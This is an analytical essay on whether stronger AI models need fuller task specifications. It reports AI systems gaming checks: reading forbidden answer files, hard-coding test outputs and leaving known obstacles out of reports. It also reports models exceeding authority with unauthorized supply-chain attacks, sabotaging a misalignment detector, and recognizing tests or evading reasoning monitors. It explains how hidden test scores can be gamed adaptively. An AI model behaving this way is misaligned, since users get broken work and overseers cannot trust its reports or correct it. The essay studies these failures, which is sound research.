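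The low rates are hard to interpret because they don't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. A single failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so 0.8% must be an average over repeated runs or a partial score. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model hacks one scenario nearly every time, which an expert might fix with a single new clause, or that it hacks each scenario about one time in 25, which would leave no particular gap to close. Neither rate is an estimate of how much ordinary accepted work is wrong, since that also depends on the work.

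The missing rule may be one reason that CheatBench's rates are so much higher, but the tests also used different model versions and different tasks, and CheatBench put a complete answer within reach every time. OpenAI's model did best in both tests, while xAI's rates were above 50% in both, so some of the difference between developers seems to persist when the test changes.

Experiments that change only the instructions are better evidence of a written rule's effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems, but most of its cheating on real bugs remained. AISI's tasks had stated limits, and the two known rates are far below those in CheatBench, but the models and temptations also differed. A written rule therefore probably explains some of the gap between the two tests, though not necessarily most of it. Running CheatBench with and without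 one sentence forbidding use of the file would show the rule's effect much more clearly.

Some of the behavior that CheatBench counts as cheating may result from a reasonable reading of an unclear task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on only 5% of the game tasks but on all the tasks that involved preparing complex reports and answering knowledge questions. A person writing a report would normally read any relevant file in the folder, whereas looking up the solution to a game defeats its purpose. Fable may have been following these customs, in which case its 100% rate doesn't show that it disregarded what the user wanted.

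That explanation doesn't account for what one of Anthropic's Opus models did while designing a protein. After seven failed attempts, it found a file containing another agent's finished calculations. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then read the file a second later.

If the missing rule does explain most of the cheating, the result weakens both sides of the argument. The objection depends on models supplying unwritten terms on their own, and these models would have failed to do so. But a rule against using ready-made answers is quick to write and applies to all ten categories. Experts would have to write down more than the objection implies, though there is no obvious reason for the rule to get longer with each generation of models.

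### Successive models from OpenAI

Comparisons between a developer's successive models are more direct evidence about whether λ falls as models improve. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a planted shortcut on difficult hacking problems.

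AISI found a change in the opposite direction that same month. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model can behave better in everyday coding work and still be more likely to exceed its authority in a hacking task, especially if it can now carry out attacks that earlier models couldn't. AISI's result is more worrying for premise 3 because the potential damage is greater.

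Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. So a newer model can fall short of its developer's standards for following intentions, even when the developer is working on that problem.

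OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting, one of the two problems with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, had therefore got worse since GPT-6 Astra in at least this respect. The findings don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra.

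GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker, so the overall evidence is mixed. OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes λ harder to measure, because a model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave as it does for evaluators even when the test has no obvious evaluator. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore regards similar scores as a sign that the situation is getting worse. The concern is reasonable, but the scores can't show how large the effect is.

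### Training respect for intentions with incomplete checks

Even if a good disposition can replace much of a written specification, developers still have to train that disposition, partly by rewarding behaviour that passes checks, and those checks have gaps too. NDTV quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research organisation Palisade Research, as saying that companies reward models for "what looks good to us" and so inadvertently encourage them to lie and cheat.

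An example with two models shows why this is circular. One always tries to do what people meant, and the other does so only when the check would catch it doing anything else. Suppose a developer trains both on 10,000 tasks and the check is accurate on 9,900 of them. The two models have no reason to behave differently on those tasks. On the other 100, the second model can get a false pass whenever honest work fails, so it scores at least as well as the first and sometimes better. The scores alone therefore never favour the model the developer wants. Closing the remaining gaps in the check would take a fuller specification, which the good disposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

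But scores don't fully determine what a model learns. A pretrained model already has a broad idea of what people mean by a request, and building on that idea may be easier than learning exactly where the check fails. If training strengthens a general habit of doing what people meant, the habit can apply to situations that no check covered. Similarly, a worker who is already careful with other people's belongings doesn't need separate training for vases.

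There is good evidence that dispositions can spread in this way, although much of it concerns bad ones. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and cooperate with imaginary bad actors. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, though they had never trained it to do so.

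The same study suggests that a developer can reduce the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking leads to without repairing the tests that the model exploits. This misbehaviour fell dramatically when prompts during training told the model that hacking was allowed, and got worse when they strictly warned against it. Changing the prompt took far less work than repairing the tests, which counts against premise 4. But permission addresses only the wider misbehaviour, so a user who needs working code would still have to worry about hacking.

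Good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't always carry over to others. When Anthropic tried to correct the misaligned model with human feedback, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming. Vaid's experiments were more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. That looks like a general habit of honesty, but it could also come from training on similar tasks with faulty tests.

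Developers therefore have to test how far a disposition extends, and those tests can't cover everything either. But they can be much easier to write than a specification of all the work. A developer who plants an answer file and forbids its use knows exactly what counts as a violation, and can detect one without specifying a correct protein design or financial report. It is harder to make the planted temptation similar enough to those in real work that the model doesn't recognize it as a test.

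## Limiting the optimizer or repairing the specification instead

If a specification is incomplete and developers can't rely on the model's good disposition, they can limit how hard the model optimizes, hide part of the check from it, or repair gaps as they find them. Premise 4 holds only if all three approaches fall short. Each takes some expert effort, so it matters whether that effort is less than writing a fuller specification would take, and whether it stays small as models improve.

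### Keeping a model close to its starting point

Developers who train a language model against a scoring model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ gives the model a large KL budget. The model that maximizes this expression makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

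If the check only passes or fails work, every passing answer gets the same boost, so the share of false passes among accepted answers stays at $f/(c+f)$, as in the original model, for any $\beta$. The penalty prevents training from settling on a lookup table just because it passes, but it doesn't make accepted work more reliable.

With a graded score, the share of wrong answers depends heavily on the size of the budget. Suppose a model gives a correct answer scoring 9 in 70% of its tries, a wrong answer scoring 10 once in 1,000 tries, and an answer scoring 0 the rest of the time. Before training, about 0.1% of its high-scoring answers are wrong. After training with a $\beta$ of 1, the share is 0.4%. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger budget, and the share rises to 17% with a $\beta$ of 0.2 and 97% with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

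In practice, nobody knows these numbers in advance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the best budget by trying seven values of $\beta$. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the budget grew. With the wider budgets, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with one method it hardly declined at all. This is more evidence against premise 2 if "stronger" means more competent.

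To find the peak, the developer needs a better judge than the training signal. GPT-4 could fill that role for summaries, but for work that no model can judge reliably, experts would have to grade samples at several KL budgets. A KL budget therefore moves expert effort from writing the specification to measuring where it fails. The measurement may take only modest effort, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model. A tight budget also doesn't necessarily stop a model from exploiting flaws in the training signal. In the same experiments, models with smaller budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as summary length.

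### Stopping when the proxy might mislead

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to choose when to stop optimizing without seeing the true reward. They first ran 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids and mazes of branching choices. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward peaked and then fell as the agent optimized a flawed proxy harder.

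The rule comes from geometry. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, an optimizer that moves straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

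However, only some combinations of frequencies are possible, so the optimizer eventually reaches an edge and has to slide along it, at some angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true direction is at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the optimizer's path. If that exceeds 90 degrees, raising the proxy further lowers the true reward. The optimizer is safe from this as long as

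$$\cos\varphi > \sin\theta.$$

The left side is the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance, as a fraction of its steepest possible rate. If $\theta$ is at most 10 degrees, the developer can continue until the rate drops to 17% of the steepest. If $\theta$ may be as large as 30 degrees, the limit is 50%, and at 60 degrees the limit is 87%.

The rule prevented the decline in every trial, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule stops the optimizer as soon as any of the possible true rewards within the angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding the decline is essential. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the rule may not help at all.

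A stronger optimizer that follows the rule stops in the same place as a weaker one, so greater strength alone doesn't require a more complete specification. New tools, however, add actions on which the proxy and the true reward can disagree, so the developer would have to estimate the angle again, for example by asking experts to evaluate some outcomes. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which is hard to measure for a language model that can write almost anything.

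The developer can treat the stopping point as provisional. Karwowski and colleagues suggest starting with a rough estimate of the true reward and using the rule to decide when to collect more information about it. The rule then only postpones the work of specification, but it also shows when that work is needed.

### Sampling from the best ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a guarantee that doesn't require estimating how wrong the objective is. Taylor starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. A quantilizer ranks these actions by the objective and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them, weighted by how likely they were to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can say which apple is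 rotten, whereas picking the "best" apple by a faulty standard might select the rotten one every time.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $p(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards most actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so its probability of taking any action is at most $p(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm of ordinary behaviour}.$$

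If $q$ is 0.01 and ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit on harm, because the chance that at least one of 100 answers is disastrous is at most 100 times the chance for a single answer. But the answer it picks is on average at the 99th percentile of the scores, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, reports her proof that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit.

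A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee. The quantilizer in the example has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from ordinary behaviour. An optimizer limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could raise the chance of the one-in-a-million disaster to about 38% if the disaster scored much higher than anything else, which is the situation a developer most needs protection from.

The quantilizer's limit applies to each decision, so the risk accumulates. Over 10,000 independent decisions, ordinary behaviour would have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster, but the quantilizer's chance could be 63%. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Recording enough human behaviour to cover a new kind of work could take more expert time than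 specifying the work.

A developer could use the model's own unselected behaviour instead, but the guarantee is then only as good as that behaviour. Wu and colleagues found special-casing in two of 2,000 runs of their contest-problem experiment. If that were the base rate, a quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 might special-case up to 10% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, the limit would be 100%, so it would give no protection. Quantilizers can therefore protect against harmful actions only if those actions are rare in the model's ordinary behaviour.

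Within that range, they remove the need to list the dangers, which is an exception to premise 4. The exception shrinks as the developer asks for stronger optimization. Reducing $q$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the limit on harm 100-fold unless ordinary behaviour becomes 100 times as safe.

### The cost in unused capability

The inequality that protects the user also limits what the user can gain. Someone may want a strong optimizer in order to get a brilliant proof that ordinary behaviour produces once in a million tries, but a quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000.

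*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* offers a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Marklund and colleagues' earlier result was that a perfect optimizer may need an impractical amount of information about what people want. Here they limit that information to any positive number of bits and use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to policies that someone could have chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that some proxy and some level of optimization pressure do better than those policies alone, as long as some of the policies may turn out better than others.

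Suppose two ordinary ways of running a warehouse look equally good beforehand. A single hint about which one suits the owner better is enough to improve the average result, as long as the agent uses it only to choose between those two. An unrestricted agent might apply the same hint to every possible state of the world and choose a terrible one.

The theorem shows that useful settings exist, but not how to find them or how large the improvement is, and it could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting capability also limits the value an AI system can produce, and describe finding a remedy without this drawback as an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more negative. It predicts that a general limit on optimization would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

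The DeepMind paper describes limiting how far ahead training looks as a more promising approach. If training never rewards an action for its distant consequences, the agent has less reason to learn elaborate plans for exploiting the check. For example, an agent that writes its own tests and then the program would get no credit for choosing easy tests. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this approach, combined with approval of individual steps, avoided multi-step hacking. Someone or something must then judge whether each step looks sensible. If an expert does this, the effort shifts from writing the specification back to reviewing each piece of work, and the written check was supposed to save that reviewing effort.

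A developer who limits a new model to an old model's level of optimization can keep the old specification, but gains little from the new model. Limiting optimization pressure is therefore a good answer to premise 4 when the user needs only modest improvement. It postpones the need for a fuller specification when the user wants everything the new model can do.

### Tests the model cannot see

An agent can't special-case tests without knowing their expected outputs. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, though the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Hidden tests also catch ordinary mistakes if they are common enough. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen hidden tests miss the fault 37% of the time, and 500 miss it 0.7% of the time. But 500 tests will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a million.

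The protection wears out if the agent learns its scores. Suppose there are 4,000 hidden tests, each with a yes-or-no answer. The agent can't see the tests, but it submits 100 programs that give arbitrary answers and learns how each one scores. It reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program scores about 55% on the hidden tests, though it does no better than a coin toss on new inputs. With 400 programs, it scores about 60% on the hidden tests.

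This happens because the final program depends on earlier scores. If someone had chosen the programs in advance, the same 4,000 tests could have scored about 12 million of them with a 95% chance that every score was within 5 percentage points of the true value. When someone can use earlier scores to choose each new program, 100 submissions are enough to produce an error of 5 percentage points.

An agent can become fitted to hidden tests without deliberately trying to pass them. A developer who tries hundreds of versions of a model and keeps the one with the best hidden score is fitting the model to those tests. Reinforcement learning does the same on a larger scale if the hidden score is the reward, because every update uses that score, even if the tests never appear in the prompt.

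Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a partial remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). Their procedure compares each submission's visible score with its hidden score. If the two roughly agree, it reports only the visible score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden tests. If they disagree, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and counts the disagreement toward a fixed limit. Once the count reaches that limit, the developer needs new hidden tests.

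The total number of submissions can then grow exponentially with the number of hidden tests, and the budget of disagreements can grow roughly with the square of that number. These are growth rates, so they don't give a safe number of submissions for a particular test suite, but they show that a hidden set can stay useful for many submissions if few of them special-case the visible tests. The lookup table in *SpecBench* would use up one disagreement, while a program that works equally well on both sets would use none. A model that often special-cases would therefore exhaust the budget much faster than one that rarely does.

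The guarantee covers only how well the hidden tests represent the inputs they were drawn from, so it doesn't extend to requirements that no test checks. A suite of valid C programs can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones, no matter how carefully the developer hides the suite. The hidden tests are also part of the specification, and someone has to write them. Hiding them makes each test more useful and delays the need for more, but experts still have to decide what to test.

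### Updating the objective during the work

A person can also start with an incomplete specification and change it as the work proceeds. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the result can be ruinous if a robot fully optimizes a fixed, incomplete proxy for what a person wants, but they also prove that the person can avoid this by repeatedly updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

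Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's best result combines these updates with a robot that leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged. Each new proxy covers only two attributes, the one where extra resources would currently add the most value and the one where they would add the least. They prove that this process converges to the best possible state. The table shows this process applied to their recommender, starting from the same state as before.

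| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3.00 | 5.24 | 6.00 | 19.49 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

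Each proxy includes at most half of what the designer cares about, yet the final value is 20, compared with 14.1 for a fixed proxy covering revenue and engagement quality.

If the robot can't keep the other attributes unchanged, the person can still make steady gains under stricter conditions. The robot must not waste resources, because if it might, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off at once. The robot must also move slowly enough that the person can change the proxy before a good trade becomes a bad one, and it must not interfere with that change. Even then, the guarantee ends before the best possible state if the most valuable attributes become equally valuable and the proxy can't include them all.

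The condition on speed matters for stronger optimizers. If a robot changes the world twice as fast, the person has to check on it twice as often. Each check covers the same amount of change, so the effort per unit of progress needn't rise. But as the robot gets faster, an expert with fixed weekly hours would eventually have to slow it down or delegate the checks.

The person must also know, at each visit, how much every attribute matters, including those the current proxy omits. In the recommender, that means assessing community well-being, which was left out because it is hard to measure. The theorem assumes an expert who knows what matters but can't communicate all of it at once, so it doesn't cover one who hasn't noticed a problem, such as the fusion team before the physicists told them about the strain on the reactor.

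Updating the specification therefore moves the expert's effort from writing at the start to watching the agent work. This can save a lot of effort, because the expert deals only with trade-offs that arise. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, which could save more. They leave open the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

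### Repair before and after harm

The simplest way to find a gap is to wait until it causes trouble. Suppose each false pass does harm worth $h$ hours of someone's time, and someone notices it with probability $d$. On average, the gap produces $1/d$ false passes by the time someone discovers it, so the expected harm is $h/d$ hours. If a wrong invoice takes an hour to correct and customers notice half of them, the expected harm is two hours, and it would be wasteful to spend 40 hours looking for the gap in advance. If each error takes 10 hours to correct and people notice only one in 50, the expected harm is 500 hours, and the same search is worthwhile if it has a reasonable chance of finding the gap.

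This calculation can change as models improve, even if false passes become no more common. If a better model's mistakes look more convincing, $d$ falls and each gap does more damage before anyone repairs it. The speed of discovery also matters. In the experiment with 100 theorem-proving agents, fake proofs reached all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes, probably too quickly for weekly reviews to stop them.

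Making a harm reversible often takes a developer less work than specifying the harm. With backups, a developer can restore a database after a faulty program corrupts it, even if nobody anticipated the fault. For tasks like this, the ability to repair harm removes much of the need for a fuller specification. Repair doesn't help if the agent publishes private data or damages a machine that can't be replaced.

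Where harm is irreversible, the developer has to find the gaps in the specification before deploying the model. One way is to let the model optimize against the check in a trial where nothing is at stake, and have experts examine the highest-scoring results. The trial needs to be as demanding as real use. It also needs to use the same model, because Pan and colleagues found sudden changes of strategy in larger networks. *Embedded Agency* adds that some failures appear only once optimization is powerful enough, and that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

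Fixing the faults that a trial reveals may also leave others in place. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO designed to correct its known tendency to produce long answers. Models trained this way still over-optimized, possibly more than those trained with standard DPO, and they did worse at small KL budgets.

Trials let a developer repair the gaps in a specification that a particular model exploits, instead of trying to imagine every gap. But the next model may exploit different gaps, so the trials and repairs have to continue with each generation. If an action can't be undone, the developer can instead withhold it from the model, which again means giving up some of what the model could do.

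## What fuller specifications cost in expert time

Premise 5, that fuller specifications take expert effort, is hard to dispute. The argument's conclusion is harder to assess because it concerns expert time per piece of work. A specification that takes four times as long to write may also be used for ten times as much work, which would reduce the expert time per piece.

### Spreading the effort over more work

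The expert time per piece is again $S/N + m$, where $S$ is the time spent on the specification, $N$ is the number of pieces judged, and $m$ is the average time spent on each piece individually. Even when a machine applies the specification, someone usually has to look at disputed results, so suppose $m$ is one minute.

| Specification effort | Pieces of work judged | Expert time per piece | Total expert time |
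|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1,000 | 3.4 minutes | 57 hours |
| 160 hours | 10,000 | 2.0 minutes | 327 hours |
| 160 hours | 1,000 | 10.6 minutes | 177 hours |

Between the first row and the second, specification effort quadruples, but the time per piece falls because the number of pieces grows tenfold. In the third row, the number of pieces doesn't grow, and the time per piece triples. In general, $S/N$ falls whenever $N$ grows by a larger factor than $S$. In Wang and Huang's model, if half of all pairs of tools interact, going from 10 tools to 40 raises the number of qualities to check from 32.5 to 430. The effort per piece would then rise unless the developer had about 13 times as many pieces to judge.

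The total number of hours still matters in a field with only a handful of experts, who may not have time for the almost sixfold increase between the first two rows.

$N$ also varies enormously between uses. Many companies run their models on the same public benchmark, so the same tests check thousands of programs. When someone commissions a single database program, the whole specification effort goes into that one program, even if the agent makes 100 attempts at it. Rising specification effort is the biggest problem in one-off work like this, where an expert might do better to read the finished program. General clauses, such as the rule against writing outside the project folder, avoid the problem because a company can reuse them in every project.

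### Enlarging a set of tests

HumanEval is the older of the two sets of short Python problems on which Stroebl and colleagues measured false passes. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a system called EvalPlus to increase its average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and asked it for difficult inputs, getting about 30 per problem. A program then altered these inputs to make more, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

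With the extra tests, the pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% for GPT-4 and from 73.2% to 63.4% for ChatGPT. So about 14% of the GPT-4 programs and 13% of the ChatGPT programs that passed the original tests were wrong. One of ChatGPT's programs had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't keep its contents in order. It passed the original tests because the order happened to come out right on those inputs.

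These models are long out of date, but the experiment also shows that the number of tests is a poor measure of how complete a specification is. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per problem, and pass rates stayed within two percentage points of those with the full suite. The most useful tests caught wrong programs written by other models. When they picked tests only to exercise every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, hardly below its original score. Knowing how models fail therefore helps test writers a lot.

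Software generated the new inputs, but Liu and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 83 of the 164 problems, stating which inputs are valid, such as that a number must be positive. Without these rules, a test might use an input the function was never meant to handle and then reject a correct program. They also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions and rewrote the whole set. One faulty solution for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999, an error that none of HumanEval's own tests had revealed. The paper doesn't say how many hours this work took.

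Adding tests can also make a check too strict. Suppose each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting some correct programs, independently of the others. A suite of 16 tests then has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one faulty test, and a suite of 764 has a 53% chance. Real faults are less independent, because one wrong reference solution can spoil many tests at once. Agents hard-code answers more often when honest work can't pass, so a larger suite that nobody has audited could make accepted work less reliable.

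### Faults that experts had missed

*ImpossibleBench* took some of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI selected the 500 from 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, which covered 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500.

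Most of these flaws made the check too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced irrelevant implementation details. One set of tests imported a function by a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description asked for a fix to one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The audit was poorly suited to finding gaps in the check because it looked at problems where models tended to fail.

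OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken in that review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

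This audit recorded gaps separately. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. The two reviews differed most on this category, so the agents may have been worst at finding the kind of fault that matters most for premise 2. Both figures could be too low because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged.

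As models improve, faults of both kinds matter more to anyone who relies on the scores. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole benchmark. Some of those passes may be false, and in others the model may have known or guessed a detail that the description left out. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it remembered a parameter's name from the project's release notes.

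Mathematicians have had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its problems are very difficult, but a computer can check the answers. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in only about one in 20. A review with AI assistance then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which said in May 2026 that a thorough human review would follow. In June, a revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

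A specialist needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and days to solve the hardest, which may be why earlier reviewers missed so many mistakes. If the recorded answer is wrong, the check is over-strict and also has a gap, because it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one.

None of these audits gives expert hours, but OpenAI's figures imply a minimum number of reviews.

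| Review | Problems | Engineers on each | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| Audit of SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 |
| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

If each review took half an hour, which is a guess, the 2024 selection took about 2,550 hours, or five hours for each problem the engineers kept. That is little time for each program judged, because so many developers used the benchmark. The two later audits would add about 1,130 hours. After these audits, OpenAI advised against using one benchmark and withdrew its support for the other.

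Experts therefore kept working on these specifications as models improved. This fits the argument's conclusion, but not its reason, which is that stronger optimizers find more wrong work that passes. Much of the experts' effort instead went into finding tests that rejected correct work, a problem that became noticeable once models could do most of the rest.

### Searching for gaps with models

Fuller specifications don't have to take expert hours if models can search for what the tests miss. *TestJack* used GPT-5.5 to look for false passes among 4,487 programs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each program, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task's instructions and looked for ones the program might violate. It wrote a test for each suspected fault and kept the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. If the program failed the test, a second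 agent used the instructions alone to check that the test didn't demand anything the user hadn't requested, since an over-strict test would penalise a program just for differing from the reference solution.

| Benchmark | Passing programs | Share that *TestJack* rejected | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
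| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The 43.5% is striking because people wrote DeepSWE's tests by hand specifically to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. However, the procedure is automatic, and the figures depend on two AI agents reading the instructions correctly. The totals also combine several models, so they don't show whether stronger models produce more false passes.

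Some of the faults are hard to dispute. One task asked for a music server to record all of an album's image files in its database. The program used a database column it never created, so it couldn't store anything there. It still passed because the only graded test checked whether a folder scan found a file called cover.jpg. Another program had to report how many records it could not move because of conflicts. It always reported one, and the benchmark's test contained exactly one conflict. *TestJack* makes no claim about whether the model did this deliberately.

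The search is cheap compared with expert review. A lighter version audited a few randomly chosen programs for each task and then ran the resulting tests on all the others. On the first three benchmarks in the table, it caught 72.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected, for $4,037 in model fees. That was 84.6% less than the full audit, which must therefore have cost about $26,000. For 2,931 programs, that is roughly $9 each, less than most experts would charge to read a long program.

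The same experiment shows why specifications are so hard to complete in advance. When an agent wrote extra tests from the instructions, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any submitted program, those tests caught only 13.4% of the programs that the full audit rejected. The agent found most of the gaps only when it had a program that exposed them. For example, the tests for a web library checked that it could import cookies, and checked separately that it sent secure cookies only over encrypted connections. One program lost the security setting during import, which the tests missed because none of them covered the two behaviors together. A new model will write different programs, so a person or an agent will probably have to search for gaps again.

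### The expert work that remains

*TestJack* needs a reference solution for every task. A benchmark has one, but someone who asks an agent for a new program usually doesn't, and writing one would mean doing the work the agent was supposed to do. The reference also has to be correct, because if it lacks a required feature, it fails any test for that feature and *TestJack* discards the test. Liu and colleagues' 18 faulty solutions suggest that this could happen fairly often, even with short functions.

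Experts also have to decide what unclear instructions mean. One DeepSWE task required a flag showing whether a text display that can scroll automatically to its newest entry was "following" the end, but the instructions didn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution set it to false in that case. All 30 programs that *TestJack* examined set it to true, an equally sensible reading, and all of them failed the new test. *TestJack* found instructions with this kind of problem in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

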